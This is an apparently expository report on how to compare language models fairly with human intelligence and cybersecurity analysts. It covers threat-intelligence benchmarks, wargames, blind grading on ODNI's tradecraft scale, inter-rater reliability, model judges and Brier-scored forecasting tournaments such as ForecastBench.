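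The answer format also affects scores. With four options, a person who guesses gets 25 percent on average, and a person who half remembers a standard may recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues object that analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from a list. The format leaves out most of what an analyst does, such as deciding which question matters and saying how sure the answer is. If models are relatively better at recognising answers than at writing assessments, multiple-choice scores overstate their ability.

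Scoring rules can make the format harsher. Each threat-report question in CyberSOCEval has up to six options, any number of which may be correct, and an answer counts only if it includes exactly the correct ones. With six options, a random selection succeeds about once in 63 tries. Someone who finds three of four correct options gets no credit, so a score of 50 percent may reflect a lot of knowledge.

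People usually get less practice than models do, because researchers try out a model and adjust its prompt when it fails. When o3-mini failed to use its tools properly, Jajodia and colleagues fixed the problem by adding an instruction to its prompt. An analyst who misunderstands the form on the first question rarely gets a second chance, which makes people look worse. Researchers can easily correct for this by giving analysts a few practice tasks, with feedback, that don't count towards their scores. Practice on the actual tasks or the marking scheme would give analysts an unfair advantage, as may have happened with the business experts who wrote EuroExec's checklists and then answered its questions.

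### A realistic test without analysts' scores

CyberThreat-Eval gets many of these conditions right. Its tasks come from the daily work of a threat intelligence team at Microsoft, where analysts sort incoming articles (triage), look for more information about the important ones (deep search) and write a report (drafting). The benchmark covers all three stages. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on security data. All of these are well behind the models of late 2026, so the results are most useful as a record of which parts of the work were hard:

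| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Share of the articles analysts accepted that the model also accepted | 99% | 91% |
| Triage | Share of the model's accepted articles that analysts had accepted | 36% | 40% |
| Triage | Same priority score as the analysts | 57% | 55% |
| Deep search | Web pages with new information, per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Drafting | Extracted technical traces of an attack that were correct | 82% | 85% |
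| Drafting | Attack techniques named by the model that were correct | 28% | 35% |
| Drafting | Attack techniques in the answer key that the model found | 23% | 18% |
| Drafting | Relevance of the description of the attacker, out of 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Drafting | Relevance of the explanation of the cause, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

The triage figures here are for short descriptions of the incidents. The percentages imply that analysts had accepted 99 of the 488 articles and that GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of those 99. It would have discarded 215 articles, only one of which the analysts had wanted. That might be quite useful even though the figures look poor, since the worst mistake in triage is to discard something important. When given the full articles, GPT-4o missed none of the 99 but accepted 326.

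The extra training had mixed effects. The two specially trained models found fewer than 0.4 useful pages per incident in deep search. Chen and colleagues credit the training with much better descriptions of attackers, but the trained GPT-4o's six scores for that task match o3-mini's to within 0.001. That looks like a copying error, so the benefit is doubtful.

The analysts in this project supplied the labels and reference answers, helped write the marking criteria and reviewed output, but they were not tested against the models. GPT-4o marked the descriptions and explanations after experts had checked its judgments on about 100 articles. Since no analysts were tested, nobody knows how often a second Microsoft analyst would have accepted the same 99 articles or given the same priority scores, which makes GPT-4o's 57 percent as hard to interpret as the scores in RAND's test of policy reports.

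As in the staff college trial, a model also gets no credit under the answer key for finding something the analyst missed, which does happen. Microsoft's system identified that many routers from one manufacturer shipped with a blank administrator password, which attackers exploited. This impressed a reviewer who had read several articles on the case without noticing it.

In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected the models' output at four stages of an investigation. Their acceptance rates would need to be compared with how often the same three would accept a colleague's work without knowing whose it was.

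CyberMetric and CyberThreat-Eval don't show that people outperform models on realistic analysis tasks, because no people were scored on those tasks. Palmieri and colleagues treat CyberThreat-Eval as a correction to CyberMetric, arguing that models know facts but can't yet produce reports that analysts would accept. They are right that a quiz score isn't evidence of readiness for open-ended analysis. But CyberThreat-Eval set no pass mark, and Chen and colleagues describe the models' explanations of causes as acceptable.

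More than 20 of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed name hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurs in a complete OSINT system. That study found a rate of 4 percent under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. The survey also found no shared, open benchmark for comparing OSINT systems, and several of the human studies it covered had only ten participants, which limits what they can establish.

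### When experts and models choose differently

Some tests do give experts and models the same problem, but one with no right answer. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a wargame with 214 people from academic, intelligence, military and government backgrounds, in 48 teams. The players advised a US president about a crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats had surrounded an American carrier group. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams of players and their discussions.

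The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 16 actions, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9. All three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. The simulated discussions were short, with strangely little disagreement, and telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices.

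The number of matches with the experts doesn't measure how good a model's advice is, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action. If it did, GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, would be the best adviser, even though it was more inclined than the others to fire at Chinese vessels. If experts hold fire in half of their games and a model does so in three quarters, the model may be too cautious or the experts too reckless, and we can't tell which from the frequencies. Even when experts make the same choice, they may all be mistaken.

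The instructions make the results still harder to use as a test of advice. The researchers told the models to imitate a team of people accurately, and never asked them for the best decision. They also chose the length of the simulated discussions after seeing how it affected the models' resemblance to the human teams. These choices suit a study of whether models can stand in for human players, but an agency that wants an adviser would need to ask the models for advice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the related point that models playing such games provide data on models and not on the people who fight wars.

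Results differ even on whether models or people are more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than people. But in a December 2023 game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people kept raising the stakes against China while the AI played defensively. This may be partly because the humans playing China responded to each side separately, so the AI and the human team could soon have been facing different crises. The number of matches also changed between versions of the Lamparth study. An earlier version, with 107 experts in 21 teams, found 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4.

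The same confusion can arise with ratings. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compares five models with senior and specialist cybersecurity professionals on 18 questions about risk. The models consistently rated risks lower, which the study describes as underestimating risk. That description is correct only if the professionals' ratings were accurate. People whose job is to prevent attacks may well rate risks too high. Records of actual losses would be a better standard than either set of ratings.

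Graders can judge whether a difference in behaviour is a difference in quality if they have a standard to apply. The wargame's president gave three priorities in order: protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. Graders who didn't know which teams were human could have marked how well each plan served those priorities. The study does support a warning about predictability, since the choices varied with the model and with whether it simulated a discussion first. Lamparth and colleagues advise against using models for such decisions, and this variation may be enough reason for an agency to avoid them if it needs to know in advance what a model will recommend.

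### Secret files and scarce analysts

An ideal baseline for intelligence work would use real files and the analysts who normally read them. Outside researchers can't easily get either, because real files can't leave the agency and the people with clearance to read them already have full-time jobs. Retired analysts are easier to recruit, but they may be out of practice, which would lower the human score, or more senior than the people they stand in for, which would raise it. The problem is milder in corporate security, but Jajodia and colleagues note that real incident data is scarce because its owners keep it private.

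Researchers can invent the files instead. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) used three invented cases that are popular in analyst training and competitions. In one of them, Sign of the Crescent, the reader has to uncover a plot from 41 reports, 16 of which are irrelevant. Models of the time, including GPT-4, mostly summarised the reports and missed the hidden connections, even with software that helped them keep track of the evidence. Here too, the researchers marked the results against an answer key, the official solutions, and gave no analysts' scores for comparison.

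An invented case is safe to share and has a known solution, but it's tidier than real work. About 60 percent of the reports in Sign of the Crescent are relevant, compared with a fifth of the articles that reached Microsoft's analysts, and the clues are designed to lead to the solution. This tidiness may favour people, who tire when searching through hundreds of useless documents, though it also suits any solver that assumes every clue has a purpose. If a training case is popular, some analysts will have solved it before, and models may have read the solution. Freshly written packets like those in MA-Bench avoid this problem until they are published.

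Declassified cases are a second source. They contain the contradictions and dead ends of real reporting, and their outcomes are usually known. The known outcomes are also a problem, because declassification tends to take years and a model has probably read about them in memoirs and histories as well as in the files themselves. It can then appear to predict an invasion that it remembers. Analysts know the famous cases too, but a model may know hundreds of obscure ones, so the bias will usually favour the model.

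Jajodia and colleagues faced this problem with training incidents whose solutions were online. They had another model reword the descriptions, replaced the names of companies and users with general terms, and gave the files neutral names. They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, they changed "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" to a question about whether there was any evidence of a port scan (a search for ways into a computer) and, if so, where it came from. They also tested the models on incidents that appeared after the models' training data ended.

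Much of this would work less well for historical cases. A computer file is hard to recognise without its name, but a superpower finding missiles on a nearby island is recognisable as the Cuban missile crisis even with the names changed. Changing enough facts to disguise the crisis may produce a case that no longer makes sense. Evaluators can take the simple precaution of asking the model what the case reminds it of and testing it with half the documents missing. If its score hardly falls, it's probably relying on memorised information. A new training incident can test a model on something it hasn't seen, but few newly declassified files cover events recent enough to do the same.

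The remaining option is for an agency to run the test itself with its own files, analysts and deadlines, which removes most of the mismatches. The Microsoft project shows how much a team can learn from its own workflow, and its analysts could have supplied a baseline if some of them had done the tasks afresh. But outsiders can't inspect a secret test, and the office that runs it may already have decided to buy the model. An agency could reduce these concerns by publishing how it chose the analysts, what they were allowed to use and how they scored, while keeping the files secret.

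Agencies also have fewer models to choose from. Palmieri and colleagues point out that using a commercial model on its maker's servers sends the questions, and the intelligence drawn from them, outside the agency. Several of the studies they reviewed describe this as unacceptable for sensitive work. A model that runs on the agency's own machines may be older or weaker than the best one sold publicly. An in-house test could then understate what models can do in general but still accurately measure the one the analysts would get.

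An agency could make the public tests more useful by giving the same invented packet to a few dozen of its own analysts and to the retired or uncleared people outside researchers can recruit. If the two groups score about the same, outsiders can stand in for cleared analysts on similar packets. If the agency's analysts do much better, researchers would know roughly how far their published baselines fall short.

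## Grading written assessments by analysts and models

Suppose an agency gives the four reports on the port to twelve of its analysts and to a language model, and each writes a one-page assessment of whether the port will close. The grader should grade each of the thirteen pages only on its content.

### From packet to marks

Both analysts and models should be given the grading standards before they write. Trained analysts already work with the nine standards of ODNI's *ICD 203* in mind. A model prompted only with "Will the port close?" will probably lose marks for not following standards it wasn't given.

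A coordinator who takes no part in the grading then removes anything that identifies the author, such as names, office codes, file properties and lines like "Here is the assessment you requested". The coordinator can put every page into the same template but should not change the wording, because an edited assessment is partly the editor's work. Each page gets a random code, and each grader gets the pages in a different random order. Graders tire, and a mediocre page looks better after a bad one, so a single order would help some pages and hurt others.

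Every grader should mark pages by both the analysts and the model. If a strict grader marked the analysts and a lenient one marked the model, the model would look better than it is. The graders work alone, and the coordinator reveals who wrote each page only after all the marks are in.

The agency could grade the assessments on the scale that ODNI uses for finished intelligence, the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards. Most of the standards have four levels, from poor to excellent, with detailed requirements for each level and notes for the grader. Accuracy has three levels instead: "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These seem to describe how firmly the writer commits to a judgment, which a grader can mark long before anyone knows the outcome. According to Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, two evaluators at ODNI rate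 each product independently and discuss their ratings, and a third checks the result.

The scale has no rule for combining the marks into a total, so Marcoci and colleagues tried two. One scores each level from 0 to 3 and adds up the scores. The other sets a minimum mark on every standard for each overall grade, and is stricter about evidence and reasoning than about communication.

The choice of rule can change how a model compares with an analyst. Suppose the model's page is excellent on alternatives, relevance and argument, fair on uncertainty and on separating facts from judgments, and poor on sources. Its total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 11. An analyst's page that is good on five of these standards and fair on the sixth also gets 11. Under the second rule, the model's page gets the lowest grade, because every higher grade requires at least a fair description of sources, while the analyst's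 page could get a considerably higher grade. An agency should therefore choose its rule before it sees any marks.

### Length, style and authorship

Longer answers tend to score higher on a checklist because they have more chances to meet each requirement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured this in MA-Bench, the test of military planning briefs. With the 3,000-word limit, the rank correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the longer writer always scores higher. Without the limit, the correlation was 0.70, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. Analysts and models therefore need the same limit. How evaluators enforce it also matters. The MA-Bench team cut off everything after the 3,000th word, so 27 of Opus 5's 30 briefs lost their endings. An analyst would trim a draft that ran over, and a fair test could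 let the model do the same.

Style can earn marks that the analysis doesn't deserve. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the ODNI scale in which one grader complained that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done this badly. Another said that a report could score highly for presenting a clear message without answering the question. These weaknesses probably favour language models, which easily produce headings and confident summaries. Graders also felt that they had to penalise a writer who explained a probability wrongly, while one who gave no explanation could still get "fair". This works against analysts and models that try to explain their probabilities.

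MA-Bench closes the loophole by giving no credit for formatting, order or prose, but a brief could then score well and still be too muddled for a busy commander to use. Clear writing is one of the nine tradecraft standards, so an agency will want to mark it, preferably separately from the rest.

Knowing who or what wrote an assessment can raise or lower the grade it receives. A grader who knows that a machine wrote it may search for invented sources, or may be so impressed by its competence that they miss its gaps. The Army War College examiners all knew that their candidates were machines, and their grades could reflect either reaction.

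Removing the names may not hide who wrote each assessment, since models have recognisable habits and analysts may know a colleague's prose. Once graders have finished marking, the coordinator can test the blinding by asking them to guess which pages the model wrote. The blinding worked if they do no better than chance. If most guess correctly, the agency should report that with the marks, and can check whether graders who thought a page was the model's marked it differently from those who didn't.

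### Gemini and Copilot on the ODNI scale

In a study supported by ODNI, John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate of the programme, used ODNI's scale to rate the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models were weak at describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgments. They got their highest ratings for analysing alternatives, for relevance and implications, and for clear and logical argument.

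This combination is worrying if it holds up, because the three weak standards are the ones that help a policymaker judge how far to trust an assessment, while clear argument makes the assessment persuasive. A fluent page about the port that presents the harbour official's complaint as fact could mislead a minister more than a clumsy page with the same error.

How the models compare with analysts is much less clear. The university's summary gives no scores and omits the model versions, the number of products and graders, the source of the human scores, and whether the analysts did the same tasks as the models. The study has a human-expert baseline if they did, but not if the human scores came from finished intelligence on other subjects.

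The list of strong and weak standards doesn't settle this either, since analysts might also get their lowest marks for describing sources. And a model can only describe what it knows about a source. An analyst may be able to look up whether the informant in the minister's office has been right before, but a model that receives only the report's text can't. In the port test, the packet should include that history for both analysts and models.

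A different marking scheme might have missed some of these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues, who tested models on the work of Microsoft's threat analysts, list relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and source attribution as the criteria for written threat intelligence. Their list has no separate criterion for uncertainty or for distinguishing fact from judgment.

### How often graders agree

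Before relying on any of these marks, an agency should know whether two graders would give the same page the same mark. The percentage of marks on which they agree is a poor guide, because graders agree quite often by luck. Two people who each fail 90 percent of items at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

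A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used kappa to check the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that graded their briefs. The model and four trained planners each graded ten briefs pass or fail on the same nineteen rubric items, so each gave 190 verdicts. The planners split two to two in 26 of the 190 cases. In the other 164, the model agreed with the majority of planners 78 percent of the time.

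The planners' majority failed 66 percent of these items and the judge failed 57 percent. If both had failed items at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a fail 0.66 × 0.57 = 37.6 percent of the time and on a pass 0.34 × 0.43 = 14.6 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 52 percent. Observed agreement was 78 percent, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.54.

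The planners' agreement with each other was only 0.42, on a version of kappa for more than two graders. This isn't directly comparable with the judge's higher agreement with the majority, because a majority is more stable than one person's opinion and leaving out the 26 ties removes some of the hardest cases. When the team compared the judge with each planner individually, its average kappa was 0.40, against 0.43 for pairs of planners. In another check, the planners' average kappa with the majority of the other three was 0.52, and the judge's was 0.46. So the judge agrees with the planners about as well as another planner would, or perhaps slightly less.

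A kappa of 0.42 is low for a rubric in which every item has a written condition for passing. The planners graded without seeing the packets, which may have made some items harder to decide, but experts evidently disagree about whether a brief has made a point well enough to count.

The ODNI scale leaves more to the grader's judgment than MA-Bench's rubrics do, so graders might agree even less when using it. In Marcoci and colleagues' 2019 experiment, fifteen people graded 64 short reports on invented intelligence problems. The graders had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays. The reports came from the developers of a reasoning platform, junior intelligence analysts and members of the public. The graders trained together for two hours and then worked alone over four days. They graded the reports on eight of the scale's nine standards, omitting the one on changes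 from earlier analysis because there was none to compare with.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which does for marks on a scale roughly what kappa does for yes-or-no verdicts. They count anything under 0.40 as poor and anything over 0.75 as excellent. Averaging the marks of several graders made a large difference:

| Graders whose marks are averaged | Reliability of the total mark |
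|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

They recommend at least three graders per report. Dropping the standard on maps, charts and pictures raised the figure for three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the panel. Dropping that standard seems an easy improvement for a comparison of one-page text assessments.

In their 2018 study, Marcoci and colleagues tested whether training makes grading more reliable. Panels of three students who had read the scale but not practised with it had a reliability of 0.29. Panels from a second set of students, who first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on marks for a sample report, reached 0.61.

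The true benefit of practice may well be smaller. For the second experiment, the team picked the 13 reports on which the first students had agreed least, and extreme results like these are usually less extreme when measured again, even without training. The students who practised together then marked the same report, so they may have learned each other's habits as much as the scale. The sample was also very small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.61 runs from below zero to 0.89.

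After practice, the students agreed more on uncertainty and alternatives, but they still disagreed considerably about sources, accuracy and logic, so Gemini's and Copilot's low ratings for describing sources warrant some caution. ODNI's evaluators may be more consistent than students because of their experience, but real intelligence products are also harder to mark than these exercises.

A large enough panel averages out most random disagreement, but not a preference that all the graders share. If everyone on the panel likes headings, fifteen graders will favour the page with headings just as much as three would, and more consistently. The common template and length limit are therefore worth using even with a large panel.

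### Using a model as the judge

Many benchmarks use a model as the grader because experts are expensive. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their main judge by having a second one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrade 1,050 briefs. Gemini gave about 132,000 verdicts, compared with 190 from each of the four planners.

The two model judges, GPT-5.6 and Gemini, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68. When the team added Claude Opus 5 as a third judge, kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.61 to 0.70, well above the planners' agreement among themselves. The models agreed less with the majority of planners, with kappas of 0.54 for GPT-5.6, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.34 for Opus 5. The models seem to apply the rubric in a similar way that differs somewhat from the planners', so checking grades with a second model is a weak substitute for checking them with experts.

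Judges also differ in how leniently they grade. On a common set of briefs, the main judge gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 0.530, while Opus 5 gave it 0.638. Opus 5 scored every model higher, so the order of the models barely changed. But if experts graded the analysts' work and a lenient model judge graded the language model's, the difference between the judges could easily exceed any real difference in quality.

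Model judges sometimes favour their own writing. MA-Bench tested whether each judge scored models from its own company unusually high, and found almost no such effect. But the benchmark has no human briefs, so it couldn't test whether the judges prefer text by any model to text by a person, which is the bias that matters most for a human baseline. An agency can test for that bias by having experts and the judge mark the same sample of pages, some written by analysts and some by the model. If the judge marks the analysts' pages 2 points below the experts' marks on average and the model's pages 6 points above, its scores favour the model by 8 points, and the agency can't use them to decide which side did better without correcting for that difference.

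The planners' study also casts doubt on MA-Bench's counts of mistakes. The judge and the planners agreed fairly well about missing content, but on the 22 verdicts about critical mistakes kappa was only 0.21. Taken at face value, those verdicts show that a majority of planners found the mistake in two cases, while the judge found it in the same two and eight others. Confusion over the form may explain part of the disagreement, because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, and thirteen of the benchmark's items had the opposite wording at the time. The team corrected those thirteen items before grading the benchmark. Even so, the finding that models make about four of the listed mistakes per brief is less reliable than the finding that they leave a lot out.

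The judge also never saw the packets. It compared each brief with the rubric, which states the right answer for every item, so a brief could cite a nonexistent report without losing points unless a rubric item covered it. Air University published a research question from Air Force intelligence staff about how to verify that a model's work is traceable to its sources. Graders can't verify that from a rubric alone, so at least one grader of the port assessments should check every citation against the four reports.

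The choice of criteria also matters. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) designed a language-model judge for the reports that security teams write about possible attacks. They based its checklist on 13 public guidelines, then interviewed 15 practitioners because guidelines often leave out what experienced reviewers look for. The criteria include how well a report ranks the next actions and whether it suits the reader's role. The same approach could be used for intelligence assessments, whose reviewers surely apply criteria that appear in no directive.

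Okada and colleagues report that, with this checklist, their judge matched veteran practitioners' ratings of reports more closely than earlier model judges did. Because the judge is meant to match the veterans' opinions, it will also reproduce any bad habits they have.

### Entering the human answer as a competitor

Graders can compare two pages and pick the better one instead of marking each on a scale. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases from fields such as finance, computer failures and accident investigation. In each case, a model gets the facts without the conclusion and proposes explanations worth investigating, much as an analyst would list possible explanations for the four reports on the port.

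A model judge compared the answers two at a time. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured whichever answer came first. It could rate one answer better or much better than the other, or the two about equal. A statistical model then turned the results into ratings, as in chess. The judge also marked each answer out of 5, but the marks clustered near the top. In the scientific fields, at least 95 percent were 4 or higher, which left little room to tell a good answer from an excellent one.

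The contest also included the benchmark's reference answers, unlabeled. They came fourth of 16, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and won 58 percent of their comparisons. They ranked second in accident investigation but ninth in social science. Ranking reference answers alongside the others is better than using them as an answer key, as the staff college trial did with its students' brief, because a model can then place above the reference.

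These ratings don't establish that three models outperformed human experts. The reference answers began as conclusions in documents by scientists, investigators and financial analysts, but GPT-5.4 extracted and rewrote them. The original writers also had the full evidence and knew how the case turned out, while the models had only the stripped-down facts. The judge rated how well grounded, insightful and useful the explanations looked, without checking which of them was true, so a broad list of plausible causes could score higher than the cause that investigators found.

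Zhong and colleagues had experts judge 1,500 comparisons of the same kind. The experts and the judge ranked the competitors in nearly the same order overall (rank correlation 0.90), but agreed much less in biomedical science (0.53). Rankings can also be similar when the experts and the judge disagree on many individual pairs, because errors in opposite directions cancel out across hundreds of comparisons.

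For the port question, the agency could enter its analysts' pages in such a contest. Graders would see one page by an analyst and one by the model, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they would rather send to the minister. If they chose the model's page about half the time, they would have no overall preference. They should still mark both pages on the ODNI scale, because even the better page may not be good enough to send.

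## Scoring forecasts against what happened

If the analysts and the model each give a probability that the government will close the port by the end of 30 April, the agency can later score them all against what happened, using one formula. This doesn't require graders, who may disagree about how well a page describes its sources. The agency must define in advance what counts as closing the port, since a ban that exempts grain ships could start an argument later.

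### The Brier score

The usual formula is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so for a single forecast:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

An analyst who gives an 80 percent chance that a port will close scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it closes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays open. Lower scores are better. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so an analyst who averages more than that would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

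The formula gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. An analyst who believes the chance is 80 percent, and says so, has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100 percent to look decisive, or 60 percent to be cautious, worsens the expected score to 0.20.

ICD 203's vocabulary is rather coarse for scoring forecasts. If the port closes, an analyst who wrote "likely" and meant 56 percent should get 0.19, while one who meant 79 percent should get 0.04. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, suggests asking analysts for the number that best matches their wording, or taking the middle of the range, which is 67.5 percent for "likely". Having analysts write down a number from the start would be simpler.

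One outcome is weak evidence for or against a forecaster's skill, because even a good forecaster's 80 percent predictions should fail one time in five. A comparison needs many questions, and the average score across them combines two abilities.

Calibration means that the events a forecaster calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose a ministry asks which of ten ports will close, and three do. An analyst who says 30 percent for every port is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a shipping company which ports to avoid, and has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). An analyst who says 80 percent for the three that close and 20 percent for the other seven is badly calibrated, because everything this analyst called 80 percent likely happened, but has a better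 average score of 0.04.

In a tournament in late 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus found that its professional forecasters and the best bot were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they discriminated better between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. An agency can partly correct poor calibration by adjusting a forecaster's probabilities, but it can't correct poor discrimination this way.

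### How accurate intelligence analysts are

Some of the best evidence comes from Canada, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 of an intelligence agency's forecasts, covering March 2005 to December 2011, against what happened. The analysts were right about three-quarters of the time and were well calibrated, according to *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014), a blog post that quotes The Economist's account of the research. Mandel adds that the analysts were more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policymakers, possibly because they expected to answer for their mistakes.

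Real analysts made these forecasts in their ordinary work, and few tests of language models can draw on such data. But whether three-quarters is a good result depends on how hard the questions were, and a fair comparison would need a model to answer the same questions. It's too late to run that comparison, since a model may well have read how the questions turned out.

The US evidence involves a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. The share price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The US intelligence community had a market like this on a classified network, open only to its own analysts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the market. The reports described likelihoods in words,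 so five experienced analysts read each forecast in context and estimated the probability it implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than those estimates.

That seems to show that ordinary reports are less accurate than a market. Mandel reanalysed the data and found a problem with the readers, who had also given their own forecasts before and after reading:

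| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the reports | 0.194 |
| Readers' first estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the reports | 0.150 |

Taken literally, a score of 0.252 means that the reports were no better than answering 50 percent every time. But the readers who forecast more accurately themselves also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The score therefore depends on the readers as well as the reports. The readers' own forecasts improved after they read the reports, which suggests that the reports contained useful information that their estimates of the reports' forecasts failed to capture. Some of that improvement may have come from later news, since the readers had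 by then considered what happened after each report appeared.

The scores near 0.19 are a rough baseline for US analysts on those 99 questions, whether they worked alone or through the market. Mandel recommends a cleaner trial in which analysts working in the usual way and analysts using the market answer the same questions. An agency could give a model the same questions on the same day.

### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30 percent

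Many accounts of forecasting say that talented amateurs have beaten analysts with access to classified information. The claim comes from a four-year tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes teams competing for the best Brier scores on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, had thousands of volunteers and each year named the top 2 percent "superforecasters".

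In his November 2013 Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*, David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. He attributed this to a participant in the project and gave no data.

The study that people usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues compared the project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius can't have relied on the finished study. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they don't know what he had seen.

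They also point out that the study did not test superforecasters as a separate group. Its best method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent. Both writers work for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and had itself described the result imprecisely. Their correction is more credible because it makes their employer's product look less impressive.

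The lead may owe a lot to how the project combined its forecasts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, technicalities and Yagudin (2022) note that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both used prediction markets. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods were within 2 percent of it.

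It's also unclear how much the analysts knew about the subjects of the questions. They chose which ones to answer, and a commenter on the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been making forecasts about the rouble.

The evidence supports only the claim that forecasts from a large group without secret information, combined using good statistics, were about a third more accurate than those from a prediction market of analysts who had access to it. The reviewers knew of no study that directly compared superforecasters with analysts.

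### ForecastBench

Superforecasters have since become the usual human standard for language models, mainly because of ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It issues new questions every two weeks, all about events that haven't happened yet (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

The benchmark uses live questions because tests on past events are hard to trust. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis from Metaculus, discusses one such test, in which a model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The model won only after a statistical correction that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd, and its searches may have turned up articles from after the supposed cut-off date.

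Half of the ForecastBench score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a set period than its recent average. The other half comes from market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date, which is close to what an intelligence agency might want to know.

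The human score dates from July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days to make forecasts. Each started with 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer further questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median became the human forecast.

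The superforecasters scored 0.096, the median forecast from 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. In these first results, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on market questions that were still open against the crowd's latest estimate, so some scores depended on opinion instead of an outcome.

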